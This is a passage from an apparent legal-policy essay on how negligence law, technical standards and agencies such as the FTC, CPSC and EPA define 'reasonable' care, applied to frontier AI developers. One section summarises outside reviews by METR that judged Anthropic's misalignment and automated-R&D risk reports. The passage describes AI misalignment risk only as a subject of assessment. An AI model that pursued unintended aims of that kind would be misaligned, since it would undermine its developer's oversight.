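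Sharma wants legislators to create a profession rather than wait for judges to recognise one. Engineers would need a licence to build commercial AI products, would have to meet technical and ethical standards, and could lose the licence for malpractice. This would give them a strong reason to refuse an order to release a product too early. Sharma's example is the COVID-19 pandemic, when developers built hundreds of AI tools for hospitals within months, some in four weeks. Researchers later found basic errors and concluded that none was ready for patients, though hospitals were already using some.

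The obvious objection to deferring to AI engineers' customs is that the field has neither licences nor settled practices. Choi thinks the lack of licences is irrelevant, because medicine and law had barely organised themselves when courts first gave them special treatment. On the lack of settled practices, Sharma replies that a field's immaturity is the best reason to professionalise it. That is a good answer for a legislator, but it doesn't help a judge much, because a judge cannot defer to customs that do not exist yet.

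A malpractice standard would also let the AI industry decide how much risk to impose on people who may never have dealt with the developer, such as those harmed in a cyberattack that its model made possible. Patients, by contrast, choose their doctors, who owe them loyalty. New York's highest court has refused to put carmakers in the same category as doctors and lawyers. Unless legislators act on Sharma's proposal, AI developers should expect courts to hold them to ordinary reasonable care, with industry custom as evidence of what that requires.

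### Why custom is weak evidence at the frontier

Industry custom is most persuasive when many companies have tried different precautions for years and settled on the ones worth their cost. Very few companies train the most capable AI models, so a shared practice may show only that they copied one another. The models also change quickly, so a test that was adequate a year ago may miss new capabilities.

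The companies also have similar reasons to spend too little on safety. Kierans and colleagues point out that competition pushes them to put new capabilities first. A tug owner who kept losing barges would presumably have lost customers, but the victims of an AI disaster may not be the developer's customers. If every developer skimps on safety, each can cite the others' practice in its defense. Much of what they do is secret, so an expert witness may struggle to say what the custom is.

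Custom is more useful against a developer than in its favour. If two rivals screen every request for help with dangerous pathogens and a third does not, the rivals' practice is good evidence that screening was feasible and affordable. But Choi thinks a reasonable developer would not have to adopt cutting-edge research, especially if it was not yet well established in practice. A method that exists only in a research paper differs from the radios of 1928, which anyone could buy.

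### Technical standards and system cards

Published standards might give a court a firmer guide than custom. The best known in the United States, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, is voluntary, but Kierans and colleagues argue that such standards already carry legal force because courts can use them to decide what was reasonable. "Legal force" slightly overstates their effect. Choi expects compliance with a good standard to be persuasive evidence of care but not automatic proof, unless a statute gives it more weight.

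The bigger problem is that the framework lists broad aims such as safety, fairness and resilience but leaves the choice of measures and thresholds to "human judgment". It also acknowledges a "current lack of consensus on robust and verifiable measurement methods". One developer could follow it with a week of tests and another with six months, and a jury would learn little from their compliance about which had been careful enough.

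ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for how organisations manage AI, has a similar weakness. It requires an organisation to assign responsibilities, assess risks, audit itself and correct the problems it finds, and an outside auditor can certify that it does. A certificate is evidence of an orderly process but does not establish that a particular model was safe enough to release. Both documents would be more useful as evidence against a company that had ignored them, for instance one that had never made anybody responsible for assessing risks.

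Developers' publications, such as the safety frameworks that SB 53 requires, are more specific. A system card, published with a new model, describes the tests the developer ran and their results. A plaintiff can compare the two documents with each other and with those of rival companies. But both are the company's own account of its work, and it decides how much detail to include.

### Outside reviews

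An outside review gives a jury a view other than the developer's. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote one, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, was low as of July 2026.

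Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because its models had limited capabilities, not because of its safeguards or training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". In a lawsuit, Anthropic's lawyers would rely on the conclusion and the plaintiff's lawyers on the reasons for it. In Hand's terms, a low probability of harm justifies lighter precautions for those models, but the same precautions might not be enough for more capable ones. After such a review, a developer would find it hard to claim that nobody had pointed out the weaknesses.

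Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but made no redactions. METR had much more access for a later review of a different danger, that AI systems might automate research and development. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. In its earlier *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR criticised Anthropic's February report on the same danger because it did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low.

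METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was published alongside the November review. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the reviewers had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster, so the reviewers' greater access did not let the public see more of the evidence. A plaintiff could ask a court to order Anthropic to disclose that evidence, probably under a confidentiality order, so a jury might eventually see more than METR's readers did.

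### When a company breaks its own rules

Suppose a developer's policy promises outside testers two weeks with every new model before release. The company is in a hurry and gives them three days. Someone then uses the model in an attack that more testing might have prevented. The policy helps the plaintiff because it shows that the company recognised the danger and thought two weeks of testing practicable.

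Courts usually admit evidence that a defendant broke its own internal rule, but they do not treat the violation as proof of breach. In *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968), which arose from a fatal collision with a police car, the California Supreme Court held that jurors should have been able to consider the police department's safety rules for emergency driving. The jurors still had to decide for themselves what reasonable care required.

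The main reason not to treat a broken safety promise as proof of breach is that a company may promise more than the law requires. The medical malpractice Restatement takes a similar approach to practice guidelines. As Nikolic explains, following an authoritative guideline can help to clear a doctor, but departing from one cannot by itself prove a breach, partly because guidelines often recommend more than competence requires. If a broken promise were proof, the developer that allowed three days of testing would automatically be in breach, while a rival that promised nothing and tested nothing could still argue that it was careful.

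SB 53 is stricter than negligence law, because a large developer that breaks its published framework violates the statute even if the framework was too demanding. In a negligence suit, following a lax policy is not by itself a defense. Judge Learned Hand refused to let a whole industry set its own standard of care, and a single company has a weaker claim to do so.

### Does this discourage strict policies?

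Even when used only as evidence, a strict safety policy carries a legal risk that a vague one avoids. If Anthropic had not set an early warning threshold, METR could not have said that Anthropic might have crossed it. Companies also revise their thresholds. For example, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Such changes can be justified, but if an accident followed, a plaintiff's lawyer would compare the old and new versions.

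American evidence law already addresses part of this problem. If a company improves its precautions after an accident, the plaintiff generally cannot use the improvement to prove negligence, because companies might otherwise hesitate to improve them. That protection does not cover a policy written before the accident, so a cautious lawyer may advise a developer to write that it "may consider" outside testing instead of promising to arrange it.

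Some evidence points the other way. Kierans and colleagues describe research on the nuclear industry in which judges, lawyers and insurers indicated that thorough records of how a company manages risk can reduce its liability and make insurance easier to get. This is evidence of what professionals expect, not of how cases turned out, but it fits Viscusi's experiment, in which the carmaker did best when its risk analyses had led to real improvements. A developer can also limit the danger by separating firm commitments from goals and recording its reasons whenever it makes an exception.

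### Choosing not to look

A company might go further and avoid studying a risk at all, so that there are no test results to quote against it. Kierans and colleagues write that Japan's nuclear industry engaged in "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge before the Fukushima disaster of 2011. Negligence law discourages this by holding companies responsible for what they should have known as well as what they knew. In Choi's view, an AI developer could not excuse itself by pleading ignorance of a commonly used technique.

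The *T.J. Hooper* was itself about a failure to detect danger. Hand held the tugs' owner liable for not providing radios, whose only use would have been to warn the captains. He was equally critical of the barges' owner, whose pump inspections he called "perfunctory".

The duty to investigate does not require a reasonable developer to run every conceivable test, because tests take time and money. The plaintiff also has to show that the missing test would have prevented the harm. That was easy in the 1932 case, because the captain of the *Montrose* had admitted that he would certainly have taken shelter if he had heard the forecast. In an AI case, the plaintiff would have to prove that the test would have revealed the danger and that the developer would then have acted on it. The developer's own policy may help prove the second point, because a company that had promised to withhold any model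 that failed the test could hardly argue that it would have released this one anyway.

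## How do regulators give the word content, and must courts follow them?

Even with evidence of custom and company policies, jurors must decide for themselves which precautions would have been enough. An agency can answer part of that question in advance, because it investigates many companies and can publish its conclusions. Data security is the best American example. Since the early 2000s, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, has used a statute that doesn't mention data security to pursue companies for failing to take reasonable care of personal information.

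### The unfairness test

Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". The FTC's first security cases relied on deception. In 2002, for example, it settled with the drug company Eli Lilly, which had promised customers privacy and then revealed the email addresses of hundreds of Prozac users in a single message. In 2005 the FTC relied on unfairness alone in a case against the retailer BJ's Wholesale Club, on the theory that a company could break the law without having promised anything.

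Congress wrote a definition of unfairness into the Act in 1994. A practice is unfair only if it meets three conditions:

- it causes consumers substantial injury, or is likely to;
- consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury themselves;
- benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh the injury.

This test is close to the Hand formula. The first condition covers the likelihood and severity of harm, and the third covers the burden of precautions, since a company that skips one may pass the savings on in lower prices. The second has no counterpart in the formula, but it is easy to meet in data security because a hotel guest can't inspect the hotel's firewall.

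The meaning of "likely" is more disputed. In its case against LabMD, a medical laboratory, the FTC held that a practice may be unfair if the potential injury is large, even if its likelihood is low, according to Paul Hastings' *11th Circuit to FTC*. The federal appeals court that suspended the FTC's order in 2016 doubted that "likely" could include a low likelihood. This disagreement would matter a great deal if the FTC ever used its unfairness power against an AI developer over a small chance of catastrophe.

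### Settlements that companies read as precedent

By August 2015 the FTC had brought more than 50 data security cases, according to *Third Circuit Green Lights FTC Data Security Authority* (2015). Nearly all ended in settlements. A settlement normally produces a public complaint, which lists what the FTC thinks the company did wrong, and a public consent order, which sets out what the company agrees to do, often for 20 years.

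No court decides whether the company's security was reasonable, but lawyers study the documents as if one had. The law professors Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog argued in 2014 that the settlements had come to work much like case law. FTC staff also turned the settlements into advice for businesses, in a 2007 brochure on protecting personal information and in *Start with Security*, from 2015, which lists ten lessons from the cases, such as collecting no more data than the business needs.

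Companies can learn more from these materials about what to avoid than about what would be enough. A typical complaint lists several failures that, "taken together", made the company's security unreasonable. Readers cannot tell whether any one failure alone would have broken the law, or which improvement would have satisfied the FTC. The verdict form in K.G.M.'s case left platform designers with a similar problem.

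### Wyndham and fair notice

Hackers broke into the computer systems of the hotel company Wyndham three times in 2008 and 2009. They allegedly compromised more than 619,000 payment cards and ran up $10.6 million in fraudulent charges, according to Cooley's *Third Circuit Upholds the FTC's Data Security Enforcement Authority* (2015). The FTC sued Wyndham in 2012, alleging, among other failings, that it had not used encryption, firewalls or hard-to-guess passwords (Gibson Dunn, 2015).

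Wyndham asked the courts to dismiss the case, arguing that the FTC had no power over data security and had never told companies which precautions the law required. In 2015, the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected both arguments and allowed the FTC to sue without first making rules.

The court reasoned that the notice a company is due depends on who interprets the statute. If an agency asks a court to defer to its interpretation, companies must have been able to identify that interpretation with "ascertainable certainty". But Wyndham had insisted that the FTC had issued no interpretation that deserved deference. The court would therefore interpret the statute in the ordinary way, which required only that Wyndham could have foreseen that a court might find its conduct unfair.

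By that measure, Wyndham had ample notice. The statute described a cost-benefit test, the 2007 brochure recommended several of the measures Wyndham allegedly lacked, and earlier FTC complaints had criticised similar lapses. The court found the consent orders of little use because they contained no admission of liability and dealt with future conduct. Orrick's *Third Circuit to Wyndham* (2015) nevertheless advised companies to adapt to consent orders as well as guidelines, which was sensible advice for a company that wanted to avoid an investigation.

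The case was easier because the FTC alleged that Wyndham had no firewalls at critical points, rather than weak ones, and because the company had suffered two attacks before the third. When Wyndham warned that the FTC might next sue supermarkets for failing to sweep up banana peels, the court replied that a supermarket where 619,000 customers slipped would hardly deserve immunity. The court accepted that some cases would be borderline, but it held that fair notice does not require a law without them. Wyndham settled in December 2015, so no court decided whether its security had been unreasonable.

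For AI developers, the decision means that an agency can enforce an open standard before it has written detailed rules, at least against a company that has skipped basic precautions. A developer whose tests were merely less thorough than they might have been would have a better chance of winning, though mainly by showing that its care was reasonable. (Fair notice is also one of the concerns behind the constitutional doctrine against vague laws.)

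### LabMD and the order that nobody could enforce

In 2005 a billing manager at LabMD installed a file-sharing program on a work computer. The program exposed a file with the names, birth dates, Social Security numbers and medical information of 9,300 people. A security firm found the file and told LabMD, hoping for a contract, as National Law Review's *Vague FTC Order Addressing Data Security Struck Down* recounts.

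The FTC brought a complaint against LabMD before its own administrative law judge, who dismissed it. The commissioners overruled him in 2016 and ordered the company to set up a "reasonably designed" security programme. According to National Law Review's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates FTC LabMD Order*, the programme had to include a risk assessment, reasonable safeguards against the identified risks, oversight of vendors and adjustments based on testing.

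The Eleventh Circuit vacated the order in June 2018. The court assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD's negligence was an unfair practice but objected to the remedy, according to Justia's *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2018). The order required LabMD to replace its programme "to meet an indeterminable standard of reasonableness", in the court's words as quoted in Mondaq's *Eleventh Circuit Concludes FTC Data Security Order Unenforceable*, but did not require it to stop any specific practice.

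To show the difficulty, the court imagined the FTC trying to enforce the order by asking a judge to punish LabMD for leaving out a particular safeguard. The FTC's expert testifies that a reasonable programme needs it, and LabMD's expert testifies that it does not. Because the order never mentions the safeguard, the judge cannot find a violation without adding a new duty. The FTC could then return with a complaint about another missing safeguard, and the judge would gradually take over managing LabMD's security.

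Courts also hear negligence cases in which experts disagree about what was reasonable, but the consequences differ. A defendant who loses a negligence case pays for harm it has already done, while a company that disobeys an order can face penalties or contempt of court. Courts therefore expect prohibitions in such orders to be stated "with clarity and precision", a phrase quoted in Hunton's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates FTC Data Security Order*. Read together, *Wyndham* and *LabMD* allow an agency to accuse a company of having been unreasonable but may require it to be specific when it orders the company to improve.

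The court in *LabMD* assumed that the FTC was right about unfairness, so the decision does not call the agency's whole authority over data security into question, as some lawyers thought. The FTC responded in 2020 by announcing more detailed orders, with requirements such as encryption, access controls and yearly staff training. The injunctions that California's SB 1047 would have allowed before any harm would also have needed to be specific. If a judge had simply ordered a developer to "take reasonable care", the same dispute over what the order required would have arisen at the first sign of disobedience, so the Attorney General would have had to propose particular tests or safeguards.

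### The Safeguards Rule

The FTC moved closer to fixed rules in finance, where Congress had given it clearer power. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 required several agencies to "establish appropriate standards" for protecting the customer information that financial companies hold. The FTC's Safeguards Rule covers companies that banking regulators do not supervise for this purpose, such as mortgage brokers, payday lenders and car dealers that arrange loans.

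The original rule, from 2002, required each company to have a written security programme that suited its size, its activities and the sensitivity of its data. In 2021 the FTC kept that general duty and added specific controls. Among other things, a company must:

- put a qualified person in charge of the programme;
- assess its risks in writing;
- encrypt customer information in storage and when sending it over outside networks;
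- require more than a password to log in;
- generally delete customer information within two years of last using it to serve the customer;
- monitor its systems continuously, or test their defences every year and scan them for weaknesses every six months.

Two commissioners dissented, fearing that a prescriptive list would divert money from the precautions that suited a particular company. The rule partly addresses this concern by allowing exceptions. For example, the person in charge can approve another effective control if encryption is not feasible, and companies with information on fewer than 5,000 consumers are exempt from some of the duties.

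In Kaplow's terms, the FTC had set much of the standard's content before the event rather than after it. But it took nearly two decades to do so and had many breaches to learn from. It could also borrow from a 2017 cybersecurity regulation by New York's Department of Financial Services, the agency that now oversees frontier AI developers under the state's RAISE Act. An AI regulator writing an equally specific list today would have much less evidence about which safeguards work.

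### California's list and the Sedona formula

California law requires businesses to use "reasonable security procedures and practices" for personal information. In a February 2016 report on data breaches, the state's Attorney General, Kamala Harris, tried to explain what that meant. She described 20 controls published by the Center for Internet Security, a non-profit organisation, as a minimum for every organisation that collects personal information. She concluded that failing to implement every control that applied to an organisation's circumstances "constitutes a lack of reasonable security".

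This gave businesses an unusually clear answer, but it came in a report, not a regulation. In 2021 the Center also reorganised its controls and reduced their number to 18. A business that wanted to follow the 2016 advice would now have to decide whether the Attorney General had endorsed a single edition or later ones as well.

The Sedona Conference, a legal research institute whose working groups include judges and lawyers, offered a method instead of a list. Its *Commentary on a Reasonable Security Test* (2021) treats security as unreasonable if a different or additional control would have cost less than the harm it prevented. In symbols, a company's security is unreasonable when

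B₂ − B₁ < (P × H)₁ − (P × H)₂

B is the burden of the controls, P the probability of harm and H its magnitude. Subscript 1 marks the controls the company had, and 2 marks the alternative the claimant says it should have had. The left side is the extra burden of the alternative, and the right side is the reduction in expected harm.

Suppose a clinic spends $20,000 a year on security and faces a 4% yearly chance of a breach that would do $2 million of harm. A better login system would raise its spending to $50,000 and cut the chance to 1%. The clinic would spend $30,000 more a year to reduce expected harm by $60,000, from $80,000 to $20,000, so its existing security is unreasonable.

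This is the marginal version of the Hand formula, except that the Sedona test also counts burdens and benefits to people other than the two sides. If the new login system delayed treatment and cost patients $40,000 a year, the total extra burden would be $70,000, and the clinic could reasonably do without it. The test therefore deals with the problem of Perry's bus full of doctors, where a precaution's burden falls on outsiders.

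The two approaches can conflict. A business that left out an applicable control that cost more than it saved would fail the California report's standard but pass the Sedona test. The Sedona test is fairer to the business if someone can estimate the probabilities. For a catastrophic AI risk, where estimates may differ a thousandfold, a list of minimum precautions would be easier to apply, though someone would still have to justify what was on it.

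### What binds a court

Agencies' documents look similar to a company trying to comply, but their legal effects are very different.

| Document | Who must follow it | Effect in court |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation made under a power from the legislature | Everyone it covers | The court applies it unless it is invalid |
| Interpretive guidance or policy statement | Nobody outside the agency | The court may find it persuasive |
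| Consent order | The company that agreed to it | The agency can enforce it against that company, but it sets no precedent |
| Warning or closing letter | Nobody | It may show what the agency's staff thought, or that the recipient had a warning |

Regulations bind the public because an agency can issue them only under a power the legislature gave it and, in the federal system, usually only after publishing a draft and considering comments. In many states, a company that violates a safety regulation without an excuse is automatically negligent if the violation causes the kind of harm the regulation was meant to prevent. In others, the violation is only evidence of negligence. Compliance does not usually prove that the company was careful, since a regulation may set only a minimum.

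Section 5 of the FTC Act is itself less useful to an injured person because private individuals cannot sue under the Act. Trial courts have also disagreed about whether an unfair security practice can automatically count as negligence in a data breach suit.

Congress has recognised that a consent order proves little. The FTC can seek penalties from a company that knowingly engages in a practice the Commission has found unlawful in a contested case against someone else. The statute excludes consent orders, so a company that ignores a rival's settlement does not risk penalties under this provision.

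Letters carry even less authority but can still be informative. In a 2015 letter, FTC staff closed an investigation of Morgan Stanley, where an employee had taken customers' data, partly because the bank had sound policies against insider theft. The letter suggested that a breach alone does not prove unreasonable security, but the FTC remained free to take a different view later.

### What Loper Bright changed

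Until 2024, a 1984 Supreme Court decision called *Chevron* often required federal courts to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. The Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, in which herring fishermen challenged a regulation that made them pay for the government's observers on their boats. The Court held that judges must use independent judgment to decide what a statute means, even if it is ambiguous.

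This weakens an agency that claims a new power by reinterpreting an old law, but it changes less where Congress has openly left a choice to the agency. The Court said a statute may authorise an agency to regulate within a term that leaves it flexibility, and gave "appropriate" and "reasonable" as examples. A judge then decides how far the agency's discretion extends and whether the agency reasoned properly within those limits, but does not choose the best policy.

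An agency's latitude depends on whether the statute gives it the power to define the standard. The Safeguards Rule has a fairly strong legal basis because Congress instructed agencies to establish "appropriate" standards. If Congress passed a law telling developers to take "reasonable steps" and gave the commerce secretary power to define those steps, the secretary would have similar latitude. If Congress merely imposed the duty, courts would decide what the words meant and would treat the secretary's opinion only as advice.

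*Loper Bright* also left in place the principle from *Skidmore v. Swift* (1944) that courts may give weight to an agency's view according to how thorough, well reasoned and consistent it is. Careful guidance from an agency with technical expertise could therefore still influence a judge. *Loper Bright* did not end courts' deference to agencies' findings of fact either, and it does not control how state courts treat state agencies. New York's courts, for instance, tend to respect an agency's view where technical knowledge matters but decide purely legal questions for themselves.

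### When guidance reaches a jury

A jury in a negligence case may see guidance that nobody had to follow. The judge first decides whether the guidance is relevant and reliable enough, and whether it would mislead jurors more than it would help them. Courts commonly allow an expert to use government or industry safety guidelines to explain what a careful company would have done. Jurors may then treat the guidelines, like industry custom, as evidence of what reasonable care required, but not as proof of it.

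A brochure published before an accident can show that a danger was foreseeable and a precaution feasible. One published afterwards is weak evidence of what the company should have known, and it could strengthen the hindsight bias that Kamin and Rachlinski found. A developer can also defend itself by showing that it followed the best official advice available at the time.

Consent orders are harder to put before jurors. Federal evidence rules generally bar the use of a settlement to prove that a disputed claim was valid, partly because companies would otherwise be less willing to settle. In *Lipsky v. Commonwealth United Pictures* (1976), a federal appeals court held that a consent judgment between an agency and a company could not be used as evidence in later litigation, because nobody had decided the issues. Judges sometimes admit settlements for other purposes, such as showing that a company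 knew about a risk.

British law specifies how courts must treat some official codes. Under the Data Protection Act 2018, breaching one of the Information Commissioner's statutory codes, such as the code on designing online services for children, does not by itself make anyone liable. But the code is admissible as evidence, and a court must take any relevant provision into account.

### Rite Aid's facial recognition

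The FTC applied its data security method to AI in December 2023, in a case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. Between 2012 and 2020, the company used facial recognition in hundreds of shops to identify people it suspected of earlier shoplifting or other misconduct. The FTC alleged thousands of false matches. Over five days, the system produced more than 900 alerts for a single person in more than 130 shops across the country. Employees also stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match.

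In its complaint, the FTC gave "reasonable" specific content by listing what Rite Aid had failed to do. The company had allegedly failed to test the system's accuracy, keep poor-quality photographs out of its database, train staff properly, track how often the alerts were wrong, or consider whether errors would be more common for some groups. The FTC said false matches were more likely in shops in mainly Black and Asian neighbourhoods.

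Rite Aid disputed the allegations but settled. It agreed not to use facial recognition for security for five years, and to delete the photographs it had collected and any algorithms built from them. If it later uses a similar system, it must test the system before launch and at least once a year afterwards, under conditions close to those in its shops. It must stop using the system if it cannot control the risks. These terms are much more specific than LabMD's "reasonably designed" programme. Commissioner Alvaro Bedoya called the order a baseline for other companies, although it binds only Rite Aid.

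A developer of general-purpose models can learn from the complaint that the FTC expects testing, monitoring and a response to known errors. The complaint is a weaker guide to catastrophic risks, because a shop can count false matches and compare them with the number of alerts, but a developer has no similar record of how often its model helps someone make a weapon.

### The FTC's 2026 statement on AI and state law

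In July 2026 the FTC announced a proposed policy statement that uses "reasonable" in a different sense (FTC, 2026). It concerns AI companies that manipulate their systems' behaviour "contrary to reasonable consumer expectations for objectivity and accuracy". The statement relies on deception law, so the test is what a reasonable consumer would believe. A company could take great care to prevent harm and still deceive its customers about what its system is designed to do.

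Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) sets out the theory that secretly steering an AI system's output towards another goal may be deceptive, because companies have led users to expect that the system will try to achieve the users' own objectives accurately. An honest error caused by the technology's limits is not deceptive. A company can avoid this problem by disclosing its aims prominently, but a sentence deep in the terms of service may not be enough.

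The FTC adds in the statement that complying with state law does not excuse conduct the FTC Act forbids. It argues that the Act overrides a state law to the extent that the state law requires such conduct. Its main example is Colorado's AI law, which it thinks may push companies to alter outputs to avoid discriminatory results.

Critics see different flaws in the proposal. The digital rights group EFF (2026) argues that it exceeds the FTC's authority, violates the constitutional protection of speech and cannot displace state AI laws. The International Center for Law & Economics objects that companies can generally obey both state AI laws and the FTC Act. Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* says the proposal makes no meaningful argument for overriding state laws. Arnold & Porter notes the possible reply that federal law can also override a state law that obstructs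 the federal law's purpose, even if a company could obey both.

The objection that developers can obey both seems strong for safety laws. Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act requires developers to mislead users. Even a developer that trains its model to refuse help with weapons, perhaps to meet a duty of reasonable care, can tell users that it does so.

The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would not bind a court even if finalised. BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026) observes that a policy statement is normally the least binding form of agency guidance, although the FTC unusually asked for public comment on this one. The comment period closed on 31 July, the statement was still a proposal at the end of August, and no final version appears to have followed. Well before *Loper Bright*, the Supreme Court refused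 in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) to defer to the federal drug regulator's view that its labelling rules overrode state injury claims.

### New York's power to make rules

New York's final RAISE Act, set out in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), lets a new office in the Department of Financial Services adopt regulations "as needed" to implement the Act. The office may also consider further reporting and publication requirements, such as information about what happened after a safety incident. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that California's law grants no comparably broad power.

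The Act's opening findings mention "reasonable precaution" and "due care", but its enforceable sections do not impose a duty of reasonable care. A regulation that set minimum safeguards for every model could therefore be challenged for creating a new duty instead of implementing an existing one. The office could more easily defend a regulation that specified how much detail a published framework needs, or which facts create the "reasonable belief" that starts the 72-hour reporting period.

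The office does not appear to have proposed any such rules by early December 2026, though it has begun to prepare for enforcement. Operating as DIGIT, it opened registration for large developers on 10 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). A week later, the state's Attorney General announced a unit to enforce the Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Colorado's Attorney General has already proposed rules for that state's separate AI law.

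The department's recent work on consumer credit suggests how long New York's rules might take. The state enacted a law on "buy now, pay later" loans in May 2025. The department asked for information that July, circulated a draft in February 2026 and formally proposed rules in July 2026 (Cooley, *NYDFS Proposes Rules to Enact Buy Now, Pay Later Statute*, 2026). At that pace, a formal proposal under the RAISE Act would arrive around the middle of 2027. Unlike the credit law, which does not take effect until the department adopts its regulations, the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 with or without them.

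The department could issue guidance sooner. In September 2026 it told banks and insurers that the launch of powerful new AI models can be a reason to update their cybersecurity risk assessments, according to Law360's *NY Flags AI Models As Cyber Risk Review Factor For Banks*. It could similarly tell AI developers how it interprets the Act without making a new regulation.

Developers may find it harder to learn from one another's mistakes than companies did in data security. The FTC published its complaints, so other hotels could read about Wyndham's missing firewalls. Under the RAISE Act, incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the office's yearly summaries, which begin in 2028, will describe incidents only in anonymised, aggregated form. Secrecy may encourage frank reporting and keep dangerous details from attackers. But unless the office publishes guidance or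 the Attorney General brings cases in open court, other developers will learn little about which precautions failed.

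## When does a safety agency call a product's risk unreasonable?

If New York had kept its ban on AI models that create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", lawyers would have looked to older federal statutes to interpret the phrase. Since 1966 Congress has used "unreasonable risk" in laws on vehicles, consumer products and chemicals, and the tests developed under those laws differ widely.

### Swimming pool slides

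Congress created the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) in 1972. The agency can set mandatory safety standards, but every requirement in them must be "reasonably necessary to prevent or reduce an unreasonable risk of injury". Its first standard, issued in 1976, covered swimming pool slides. Adults who went down headfirst occasionally hit the bottom of the pool and were paralysed.

Aqua Slide 'N' Dive, which had made 95% of the slides in use in the country, had asked for a standard because it feared that officials would otherwise ban its slides or make it buy them back. It then objected to parts of the standard. The standard required new slides to carry signs warning of paralysis and to come with instructions recommending deep water for large slides. Large slides also needed a chain across the ladder, because deep water made a child more likely to drown.

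In *Aqua Slide 'N' Dive v. CPSC* (1978), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, defined unreasonable risk using a balancing test "like that familiar in tort law", which it took from an earlier case about bicycles. An agency may regulate if the severity of the injury, combined with its likelihood, offsets the harm the regulation does to manufacturers and consumers. This is close to the Hand formula, with the regulation as the precaution. The court borrowed an example from a Senate report. A sharp knife may pose a reasonable risk, because blunting it would make it useless, but a sharp knife in a child's cutlery set may pose an unreasonable one.

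About 350,000 slides were in use, and the CPSC could find only 11 cases of paraplegia in six years. Industry figures put the risk to a slide user at about one in 10 million, less than the average person's risk of being killed by lightning. Even so, the court thought the injury so terrible that almost any standard that really promised to reduce the risk would seem necessary. The CPSC lost because it could not show that its signs and chain would reduce the risk.

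The agency had never tested the signs. A member of the industry committee that drafted the standard had spent two days trying out an earlier version of the signs, and reported that few readers "did more than glance" at it. The signs would go only on new slides, although ten times as many slides were already in use as were made in a year. A consultant had tried out the chain in his back yard with his neighbours' children.

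The evidence on cost was also weak. CPSC staff expected the industry to lose 20% of its sales over six years. The signs mentioned paralysis but not how rare it was, so they might have deterred people who would have accepted the real risk. The agency published its economic evidence only after the public comment period had closed, so outsiders had no proper chance to challenge it. The court set aside the signs, the chain and the installation instructions, but left the rules on how to build slides in force.

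Judge Wisdom agreed with the result but thought his colleagues had asked for too much proof that the signs would help. He thought it took little evidence to believe that some first-time sliders would read a warning, and that the CPSC had to show only that the signs would reduce the risk. In his view, the agency lost because it had no usable evidence on cost. The disagreement matters for AI because most known safeguards, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests, work only some of the time. Under the majority's approach, a regulator that required such a safeguard against an unlikely catastrophe would need test results showing how much it helps.

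### Asbestos

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) restrict any chemical that presented an "unreasonable risk of injury to health or the environment". The EPA had to use the "least burdensome" requirements that would give adequate protection. It began work on asbestos in 1979, reviewed more than 100 studies, and in 1989 issued a three-stage ban on almost every product containing it. The EPA estimated that the ban would save 202 lives, or 148 if lives saved later counted for less, at a cost of $450 million to $800 million.

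Those totals come to roughly $2 million to $5 million per life saved, which does not seem excessive. But in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), the Fifth Circuit examined the EPA's figures product by product and overturned most of the ban.

| Product | Lives saved over 13 years | Cost of the ban | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaskets | 32 | $207–263 million | $6–8 million |
| Paper products | 0.60 | $4–5 million | $7–8 million |
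| Coatings | 3.33 | $46–181 million | $14–54 million |
| Pipe | About 3 | $128–227 million | $43–76 million |
| Shingles | 0.32 | $23–34 million | $72–106 million |

The judges said in a footnote that swallowed toothpicks would kill more than a dozen Americans over the same 13 years, more than twice the number of deaths the EPA expected to prevent by banning asbestos pipe, shingles and roof coatings.

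Brakes and similar parts accounted for nearly three-quarters of the expected deaths, and so for most of the benefit. The judges were tempted to uphold the EPA on these parts, but declined because the agency had not studied whether older cars, with brakes designed for asbestos, would crash more often once their owners had to fit something else. The EPA had also declined to weigh the cancer risks of likely substitutes for asbestos products, such as PVC pipe.

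The judges objected mainly that the EPA had compared only two scenarios, one with no new regulation under the Act and one with no asbestos manufacture. It had not estimated what warning labels or stricter workplace controls would achieve. Because the Act required the least burdensome adequate measure, the EPA had to show that each less burdensome option would be inadequate before it could impose a ban.

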